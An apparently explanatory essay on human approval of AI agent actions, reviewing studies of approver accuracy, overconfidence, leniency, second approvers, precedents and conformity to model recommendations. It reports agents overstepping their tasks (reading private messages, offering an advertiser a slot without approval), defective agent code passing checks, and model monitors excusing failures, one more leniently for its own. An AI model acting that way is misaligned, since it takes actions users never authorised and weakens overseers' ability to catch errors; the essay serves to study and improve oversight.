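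Judging by the published averages, people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one, which accounts for all of the small gain in accuracy.

A study of twelve people can settle very little. The intervals for accuracy and time both include zero, and the accuracy interval runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. A study in which everyone tries both displays would need about 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it treats the 22 missed errors as independent although they came from at most 12 people, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

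Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the new display made people more confident because it put a green tick beside every requirement the agent's log recorded as met, even when the log was wrong. A permission prompt that repeats the agent's own account of an action could have the same effect.

### Confidence in verdicts on code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of misplaced confidence in a larger experiment, in which 36 people who knew Python supervised a coding agent through six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks provided. People failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

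Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They then fixed 51% of these defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. In both rounds, their confidence was nearly as high for the defects they missed as for those they fixed.

Time spent distinguished successes from failures better. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also reported checking more thoroughly when they succeeded. But fixing a defect takes time, and finding one probably makes people feel thorough, so neither measure would necessarily predict a failure.

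Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions (lines of code that check whether a program's output is right). The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their answers were right or wrong. Adding an incomplete explanation raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, but accuracy was 54% with such an explanation and 63% with none.

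Neither experiment used permission prompts. Their rating scales also can't be used to calculate a Brier score, because a "4 out of 5" doesn't correspond to a specific probability of being right.

### How uncertainty affects ethics boards

People who run ethics boards also think highly of their boards' work, even where they find it difficult. Baugh, Bolcic‐Jankovic and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, surveyed 148 chairs and vice-chairs of American boards. Two-thirds said that weighing risks against benefits was harder for early trials of a drug than for later ones. Yet 91% said their board did an excellent or very good job of it. Fewer were as positive about preparation, and 38% did not call their board "very prepared" to analyse the risks. A board that is only "mostly prepared" may still do well, and the survey didn't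 test whether the boards' decisions were sound, so it can't show that the chairs were overconfident.

Uncertainty about a study seems to influence votes. Wao, Mhaskar and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty about effects is a key factor influencing institutional review boards' approval*, showed 208 board members hypothetical studies in which seven features varied at random, and asked how far they approved and why. The researchers compared the strongest approvers with the strongest opponents and found that uncertainty about benefits and harms was linked to the decision, with an odds ratio of 3.5 (95% interval 1.3 to 9.8; 1 means no link). After they allowed for several answers from the same person, the estimate was 8.9 (0.93 to 85.4), so the size of the effect is very unclear. Salerno and colleagues likewise found that practitioners' permission decisions depend partly on how uncertain they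 are about what an agent does out of sight.

An approver can doubt a proposal without doubting their own verdict. For example, an approver who can't tell what a script does can be 95% sure that they should refuse it. Two people with the same doubts about a proposal may also vote differently, because one needs more reassurance than the other.

### Poor judgment or too much leniency

A low catch rate can have two causes. Approvers may be unable to tell bad actions from good ones, or they may notice that something looks odd but still approve it because they want stronger grounds before refusing. Clearer prompts might fix the first problem, but approvers who are too ready to say yes may need different instructions.

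Signal detection theory separates an approver's sensitivity from their leniency. It assumes that each request looks suspicious to the approver to some degree, and that the approver refuses those above some threshold. Bad requests look more suspicious on average, but some good requests look more suspicious than some bad ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that review recommendations, describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the reviewer. Leniency is how far the reviewer's threshold lies above the midpoint between the two.

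*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. Applied to approvers, they are

sensitivity = z(share of bad actions refused) − z(share of good actions refused)

leniency = −½ × [z(share of bad actions refused) + z(share of good actions refused)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

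The people who ruled on every action in Yan's simulated day refused 59.6% of overreach and 5.9% of the actions their tasks required. Since z(0.596) is 0.243 and z(0.059) is −1.563,

sensitivity = 0.243 + 1.563 = 1.81

leniency = −½ × (0.243 − 1.563) = 0.66

A leniency of 0 means no lean either way, so these approvers clearly leaned towards approval. With the same sensitivity and no lean, they would have refused about 82% of overreach, but also 18% of required actions.

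The same calculation works for other experiments that report both kinds of error, including the one in which Hossain and colleagues varied what the prompt showed.

| Reviewers | Bad cases refused | Good cases refused | Sensitivity | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan: approvers who ruled on every action | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 |
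| Hossain and colleagues: fullest prompt | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| Kaufman and Murali: programmers judging assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.33 |

Volunteers with the fullest prompt were better at telling requests they should approve from those they should refuse, and were less inclined to approve overall. The programmers mainly struggled to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, so making them more suspicious would mostly have led them to reject more correct ones.

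Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but calculating their sensitivity also requires their refusal rate on safe commands, which was not reported. Their sensitivity would be 0.8 if they refused 3% of safe commands and 2.0 if they refused 0.1%. The second figure is higher than that of Yan's approvers and would mean that the testers' problem was extreme leniency.

AI help can also make people more lenient. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had groups of three people judge whether agents' plans were safe. On detailed unsafe plans, the groups were right 89.7% of the time without help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with two kinds of AI assistance. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, which is consistent with the assistance making them more willing to approve. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations led people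 to require less evidence, although overall accuracy stayed similar, and that expertise did not prevent this.

### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad actions. The calculation for Yan's approvers also treats approval as correct only when the task authorised the action, which is debatable for the harmless call to the airport. Leaving out that call raises sensitivity to 2.0 and lowers leniency to 0.55.

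Pooling decisions from people with different thresholds usually makes sensitivity look too low. Suppose two approvers each have a sensitivity of 2, but one has a leniency of 0 and the other 1.5. The sensitivity calculated from their combined refusals is only 1.6.

Scoring each person separately avoids this but leaves few verdicts per score. Someone who refused four of Yan's seven overreach actions and none of the 11 required ones would have infinite sensitivity, because z(0) is minus infinity. A standard correction adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total number of actions. The shares refused become 4.5/8 and 0.5/12, which gives a sensitivity of 1.9. Such a score depends too heavily on one or two verdicts to be a good basis for ranking individuals.

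### When leniency makes sense

Leaning towards approval is not always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the threshold that produces the best results overall. Counting only the costs of mistakes, the best leniency is

ln[(good actions / bad actions) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a missed bad action)] / sensitivity

Yan's simulated day had 11 required actions and seven that overreached. If refusing a required action were as bad as approving an overreach, the best value would be 0.25. The approvers' 0.66 would be right only if the needless refusal were about twice as bad.

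When harmful requests are rare, more leniency is reasonable. Suppose one request in 50 is harmful, and the approver has the same sensitivity as Yan's group. If approving a harmful request were only as bad as refusing a safe one, the best approver would refuse only about 11% of harmful requests, because catching more would mean refusing too many safe ones. A leniency of 0.66 would be best if approving a harmful request were about 15 times as bad. If the harmful request would delete a customer database, the ratio is probably far higher, and approvers should be much stricter.

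### Sending doubtful cases to someone else

An organisation can ask approvers to refer any request on which their confidence falls below a set level. It should first test whether low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often than the rest. In the invented example, the five verdicts below 90% confidence included two of the four mistakes, the same number that five verdicts picked at random would include on average.

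In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy with the original display. People's average confidence was 5.05 when they accepted a correct answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 for correct answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so referring the least confident approvals would probably have achieved little. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, referring every task with a confidence rating of 3 or lower would have included only nine of the 43 missed defects.

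Shi and colleagues tested referring questions between people and AI models, using 3,957 questions about safety and related subjects. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and ways of measuring confidence, even the best referral rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better of the two alone. Better calibration did not necessarily make errors easier to identify. A model that reports the same confidence for every answer is well calibrated if that confidence matches its overall accuracy, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to refer.

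An AI's stated confidence can also change how confident people are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes, first alone, then with an AI that stated its confidence, then alone again. The participants' confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect. If an agent presents every request with great confidence, approvers may lose the doubts that would have led them to refer a request.

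Referral also helps only if the second person judges the referred cases more accurately than the first. If neither colleague knows what `python3 setup.py` can do, the second will probably approve it too. And an approver who says yes without reading the request has no reason to doubt the answer, so the most careless approvals may never reach a second person.

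## Ways to raise agreement and what each achieves

An organisation whose approvers disagree can write down its standards, put more information in the approval prompt, ask a second person, or apply one ruling to every similar case. Each of these can raise agreement, but they differ in how many more bad actions they stop. Applying one ruling to all similar cases can bring agreement on them to 100% without stopping any more bad actions.

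### Written criteria and norming sessions

The easiest way to raise agreement is to write down what approvers should refuse, then hold a norming session before they start work, in which they judge the same examples separately and settle their differences. The best evidence comes from researchers who had people label the behaviour of AI agents to check an automated grader.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) had six annotators agree on the written definition of each label before they began. The definitions stayed on the screen throughout, and three annotators judged each item independently. On whether an agent's action was safe, 89% of pairs of judgments agreed (alpha 0.76), and all three annotators agreed on 70 of the 84 actions. They agreed less often when rating, on four levels, how far an agent's reasoning showed that it had noticed a risk, with 64% of pairs agreeing (alpha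 0.51).

The study's overall alpha of 0.74 is inflated because it pools three questions with different sets of labels. Labels for different questions can never match by chance, so chance agreement is only about 11%, compared with 54% for the safety question alone. Averaging the three separate alphas, weighted by the number of items, gives 0.67.

Two other studies got similar results. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave four students with a background in AI the same written guidelines, including examples. The students worked in pairs but judged separately whether agents had stayed within their stated limits, and they agreed on 128 of 160 runs (80%). In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two product operations workers to label what phone-operating agents did at risky moments as safe, unsafe or no use either way. The two agreed on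 86% of 158 representative actions (kappa 0.78) and 85% of 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.75).

A written rule partly determines which actions are approved. Tang and colleagues rescored the same 200 actions taken by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under a different rule about what an agent may do without asking the user again. The share that counted as safe fell from 62.5% to 36.0%. If one approver had the first rule in mind and another had the second, they would disagree on at least a quarter of the actions, however carefully they read.

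None of these studies had a comparison group that worked without the criteria, so they can't show how much the criteria helped. The figures are also probably higher than live approvers would reach with the same preparation. Jia and colleagues' annotators saw the complete run, including what the agent's tools returned, while a live approver must decide before the action runs. The annotators also had more time. Each spent two hours on the task, or about 90 seconds per run if the two pairs split the work evenly, compared with about eight seconds per action for Yan's approvers.

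Dropping ambiguous cases also raised agreement. Shang and colleagues removed eight of their 251 items, four because it was unclear what the user had asked for and four because more than one label was defensible. That is reasonable when building a test for models, but an approver can't discard a request for being ambiguous.

For a company with ten approvers, a two-hour norming session takes 20 hours of staff time. The best requests to discuss are those on which approvers gave opposite verdicts and stood by them when they saw the request again, since these show where their standards differ. The company should then measure agreement on new requests. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), pairs of reviewers decided whether agents had met specific requirements in a simulated workday. They agreed on 90% of the requirements when they judged separately, and after discussion they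 agreed on all of them across 150 runs. Discussion settled those cases, but the reviewers might still have disagreed on new ones.

### High agreement with few shared objections

Barres and colleagues' study also shows that reviewers can agree on most tasks yet often disagree about which ones have problems. Two reviewers judged whether the situation in each of 99 tasks was realistic. Both said yes for 82 tasks, both said no for three, and they split on 14, so they agreed on 86% of tasks. When one reviewer made a judgment, the other agreed 92% of the time if it was "realistic" but only 30% of the time if it was "unrealistic". Kappa was 0.22.

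Carelessness is unlikely to explain these disagreements. Reviewers saw each task twice, with a different run each time, and gave the same answer about its realism both times in 195 of 196 cases. When one reviewer doubted a task's realism, the other did not.

In a more extreme example from Jia and colleagues' study, two annotators rated the quality of 160 test scenarios before any agents were tested, and the researchers converted the ratings into passes and failures. The annotators agreed on 147 scenarios, or 92%. But only 13 of their 320 verdicts were failures, one in each of the 13 scenarios they disagreed on, so they never agreed that a scenario failed, and kappa is slightly below zero.

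The same caution applies to *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), which reports that independent labels matched 92% to 99.5% of the time on its quality checks. Since 97% to 99.7% of items passed those checks, two annotators who passed items at random at the same rates would have matched about as often.

Permission prompts are just as lopsided, so a norming session on ordinary requests will produce agreement on what to allow, where approvers mostly agreed already. Reviewing requests that at least one person refused is a better use of the time. The criteria should also list reasons to refuse, with an example of each.

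A bad rule can also lead all approvers to the same wrong decision. If the criteria allow any command that starts with `npm test`, approvers will all agree to approve it, even if the agent has changed what the test script runs.

### Prompts that state the consequences

Approvers may also disagree because the prompt doesn't show what an action will do, so they have to guess. Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that telling them the effects improves their accuracy more than their agreement.

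One specific thing a prompt could state is whether the action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for this:

| Class | What can be restored | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changes, so there is nothing to restore | Act without asking |
| R1 | The earlier state, exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or set a budget in advance |
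| R3 | Something, but only with a person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nothing, as when information has reached outsiders | Never act without approval |

R1 applies only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent acting can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 agent tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. Sufi rated 148 of them, and 75 ratings (51%) matched the draft. Sufi put another 67 tools in a class whose actions are harder to undo, and six in a class whose actions are easier to undo.

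Because Sufi mostly approved an AI's proposals, the comparison is largely between labels drafted with AI help and ratings proposed by an AI. The 51% match therefore doesn't show how often two people would agree. It also wouldn't carry over to the full list of tools, because the sample took similar numbers from most of the classes, while 62% of the tools are in R0.

The mismatches are still useful for anyone writing such labels. They arose partly from different assumptions about whether it matters if an outsider might notice the change, who has to carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for things going wrong. Approvers would probably disagree on the same points unless the company settled them first.

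Labels can also be wrong in some circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from an ordinary text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a formatted editor. In another test, restoring an old copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased a later edit by someone else. If a prompt wrongly describes an action as reversible, approvers will probably agree to allow it.

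The classes did not reduce the number of prompts either. The default settings require approval for R2 to R4, which cover 172 of the 536 tools. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In other runs, their system flagged all 29 attacks and the simpler rule flagged 18, but the whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak.

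An approver can know whether an action is reversible without knowing whether the user wanted it. Reading private messages changes nothing, so a reversibility label would probably put it in the mildest class, yet most of Yan's step-by-step approvers refused it. The same number of them let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet as let it read bank transactions. Reversibility labels are most useful for deciding which requests deserve more time or a second person's review.

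### A second independent approver

Adding a second approver stops more bad actions only if either person can refuse. An action then goes ahead when both approve it. In Yan's experiment, 12 of 34 people allowed the agent to read private messages, so the chance that two people picked at random would both allow it is

(12 × 11) / (34 × 33) = 0.12

If two people both had to approve each action, they would block an average of 80% across the seven overreach actions, up from 60% for one person. They would also block more of the work the user had asked for. One approver allowed 94.1% of required actions, so two would allow about 89% (0.941²).

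The table compares this with other ways of combining approvers. The last two columns show how often two separate groups of the same kind would reach the same decision.

| Who decides | Overreach blocked | Required actions completed | Agreement on overreach | Agreement on required actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 60% | 94% | 59% | 89% |
| Two, and either can refuse | 80% | 89% | 80% | 80% |
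| Two, and either can approve | 39% | over 99% | 58% | 99% |
| Three, by majority | 65% | 99% | 68% | 98% |

The calculation assumes that approvers don't influence one another and that refusals of required actions were spread evenly across those actions. If all 22 refusals had been for a single action, two approvers would have completed 92% of required actions instead of 89%.

When either of two people can refuse an action, pairs agree much more often on overreach but less often on required actions, because one nervous approver in either pair is enough to produce a different answer. Agreement over the whole simulated day rises only from 77% to 80%, and the main benefit is that more overreach is blocked. Letting a majority of three decide nearly eliminates needless refusals and makes decisions more consistent, but blocks only slightly more overreach than one person does.

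Using two approvers or a majority vote of three doesn't help much when most people make the same mistake. One approver would have blocked the unrequested call to the airport 12% of the time, and two would have blocked it 22% of the time. A majority vote of three would have blocked it only 3% of the time, because majority voting makes the more common decision even more likely.

In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, the approver with the 60% catch rate stopped 12 harmful requests and refused 59 safe ones. With a second approver like those in Yan's experiment, the pair would stop 16 harmful requests and refuse 114 safe ones. The second approver would therefore stop four more harmful requests but add 55 needless refusals, and would have to review the 929 requests that the first one allowed. The extra refusals and work are worth accepting for deleting a customer database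 but not for renaming files, so most organisations would want a second approver only for actions that are hard to undo.

The results are less encouraging when approvers rarely refuse anything. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, two independent approvers would catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 0.25

or about one dangerous command in four. Matching the 89% that Anthropic's automated check blocked would take about 15 people per command.

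Even 25% is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that a command one person misses is no harder for the next person to spot. Suppose instead that 15% of dangerous commands look alarming, and that each approver catches 90% of those and none of the others. One approver would then catch 13.5% of all dangerous commands, much like Anthropic's testers, but two would catch only 14.9%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the published results can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

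Approvers share habits that would make them miss the same things. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners were more willing to grant permission when the action matched what they had asked the agent to do. They also relied on the sandbox, giving agents more freedom inside the workspace and asking for additional approval outside it. Two approvers with these habits would both be less careful about a harmful command that stays inside the workspace and looks like part of the task. They would also see the same prompt, with the same information missing. Each may also take less care because they know the other will check.

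A second reviewer adds most when the two notice different problems. In Barres and colleagues' study, a single reviewer doubted the realism of 10 of the 99 tasks on average, while two reviewers together doubted 17. If their doubts had been unrelated, the total would have been about 19, so the second reviewer contributed nearly as much as possible. The second reviewer was worth having because the two agreed so little about which tasks had problems (a kappa of 0.22), though not all 17 doubts were necessarily justified.

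A second approver is more likely to help if their knowledge differs from the first's and they decide before seeing the first verdict.

### Past rulings and a single reviewer

Approvers could also consult a record of earlier decisions. If an agent asks to export customer data, for instance, the approver would see how colleagues ruled on similar requests, why, and what happened afterwards. The record would need to include more than the verdicts that permission systems usually keep, because a later approver can't tell from a "yes" alone whether the earlier case was similar. Yan describes an earlier system, Janus, that turns a user's decision on one request into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

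Following past rulings makes decisions more consistent but not more accurate. Suppose an agent makes the same request to read private messages 100 times, and the first of Yan's approvers to see it sets a precedent that the rest follow. There is a 65% chance that all 100 requests are refused and a 35% chance that all 100 are approved. On average 65 are refused, the same as if 100 different people had each decided one. Agreement rises from about half to 100%, but one careless answer now decides all 100 requests.

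For the record to improve decisions, someone with the right knowledge would have to review a sample of past rulings, including approvals, and correct the bad ones before others copy them. Approvers learn little from their own experience, because a harmful action that causes no visible trouble looks the same as a safe one. A company should also check past refusals, or its approvers will only learn to be stricter. The evidence that feedback helps people oversee agents is thin. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more hidden defects after seeing their earlier results, but practice may explain part of that.

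American research regulation has gone further by replacing many reviewers with one. The National Institutes of Health first required a single ethics board for most of the multi-site research it funds. A similar requirement in the federal regulations took effect in January 2020 and covers most federally supported research involving several American institutions, with exceptions such as research for which the law requires more than one board.

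The rule removes disagreement between sites by definition, but the decision still depends on which board reviews the study. Nine of 12 English boards finally approved the transfusion trial in premature babies. If 12 hospitals had each needed their own board's approval, nine could have taken part. If one of those boards had been picked at random to decide for all 12 hospitals, there would have been a 75% chance that all could take part and a 25% chance that none could, so the average would still have been nine.

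A single review saves a great deal of work, and an organisation could put some of the effort saved into making the decision sounder. If three of those 12 boards had reviewed the trial separately and decided by majority, they would have approved it 87% of the time. Two such groups of three would agree about 78% of the time, compared with 59% for two single boards. The outcome would depend less on luck, although a majority vote couldn't settle whether opt-out consent was acceptable.

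A company that sends every team's requests to one central approver would likewise treat teams consistently, and would have only one person to train and test. But it would lose the disagreements that can reveal mistakes, and the central approver may know less than the user about what the agent was supposed to do. The company can recover some of those disagreements by sending a random sample of requests to a second person who doesn't see the first decision.

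### Agreement through conformity

The quickest way to make approvers agree is to show them all the same recommendation. Many agents could easily add one to a permission prompt, since an automated check may already have evaluated the action. Yan deliberately described each action without recommending approval.

*The LLM Effect* (2024) shows how strong the effect can be when people label text. Expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who worked alone matched the model's labels 43.9% of the time on average, and those who saw its suggestions matched them 71.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that the suggestions had anchored the experts' judgment. The model is now old, but a more capable one would presumably be at least as persuasive.

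*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment, gave crowd workers subjective labelling tasks. Similar workers had shown only low to medium agreement when they labelled without help. Workers who saw a model's suggestions followed them often enough to change the overall mix of labels. They were no faster, but they felt more confident. The models also scored better against labels made with model help, so using those labels as an answer key would overestimate the models' performance.

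The same thing could happen with permission prompts. Suppose every prompt to read private messages came with a recommendation to allow it, and four in five people followed the recommendation while the rest decided as Yan's approvers did. Agreement would rise from a little over half to 77%, and the share refusing would fall from 65% to 13%.

A model's recommendation is more dangerous if the model tends to accept the actions that approvers are there to stop. Barres and colleagues asked five leading models to read records of simulated workdays, without the specific requirements for the task, and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five said no for only 22% to 38% of the runs in which the agent had failed a requirement. In one case, an agent playing a television programming director offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. The five models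 judged the two runs containing that offer a total of 30 times, and every time they said the agent had done well. In 19 of the explanations, they described the offer and approved of it.

OpenAI's Astra 6.2 was the exception. It objected to 69% of the failed runs, but also to 30% of the runs that met every requirement. It was 33 percentage points less likely to object to a failed run when it had been the agent, after adjusting for how hard those failures were for the other models to catch. An automated check built on the same model as the agent may therefore be more likely to miss the agent's failures, and approvers who follow its recommendations would miss them too.

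People don't always accept a model's verdict. In the same study, reviewers first judged each requirement without seeing the automated grader's ruling. After they saw the ruling and discussed the case with each other, their agreement with the grader rose from 93% to 98%. Some of that rise may be conformity, but some must come from reviewers correcting real oversights. They still overruled the grader on eight of the 150 runs, each time failing a run it had passed.

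Shang et al., Jia et al. and Tang et al. all hid the automated verdicts from their annotators, which makes their agreement figures more credible. A company can do something similar by asking approvers for their own answer before showing the recommendation. That adds time to every prompt, so it may be practical only for serious actions. Another option is to leave the recommendation off a random share of prompts and include seeded tests both with and without it. Some of those tests should include a wrong recommendation to allow the action, because if the recommendation is always right, the company can't tell whether approvers are still judging for themselves.
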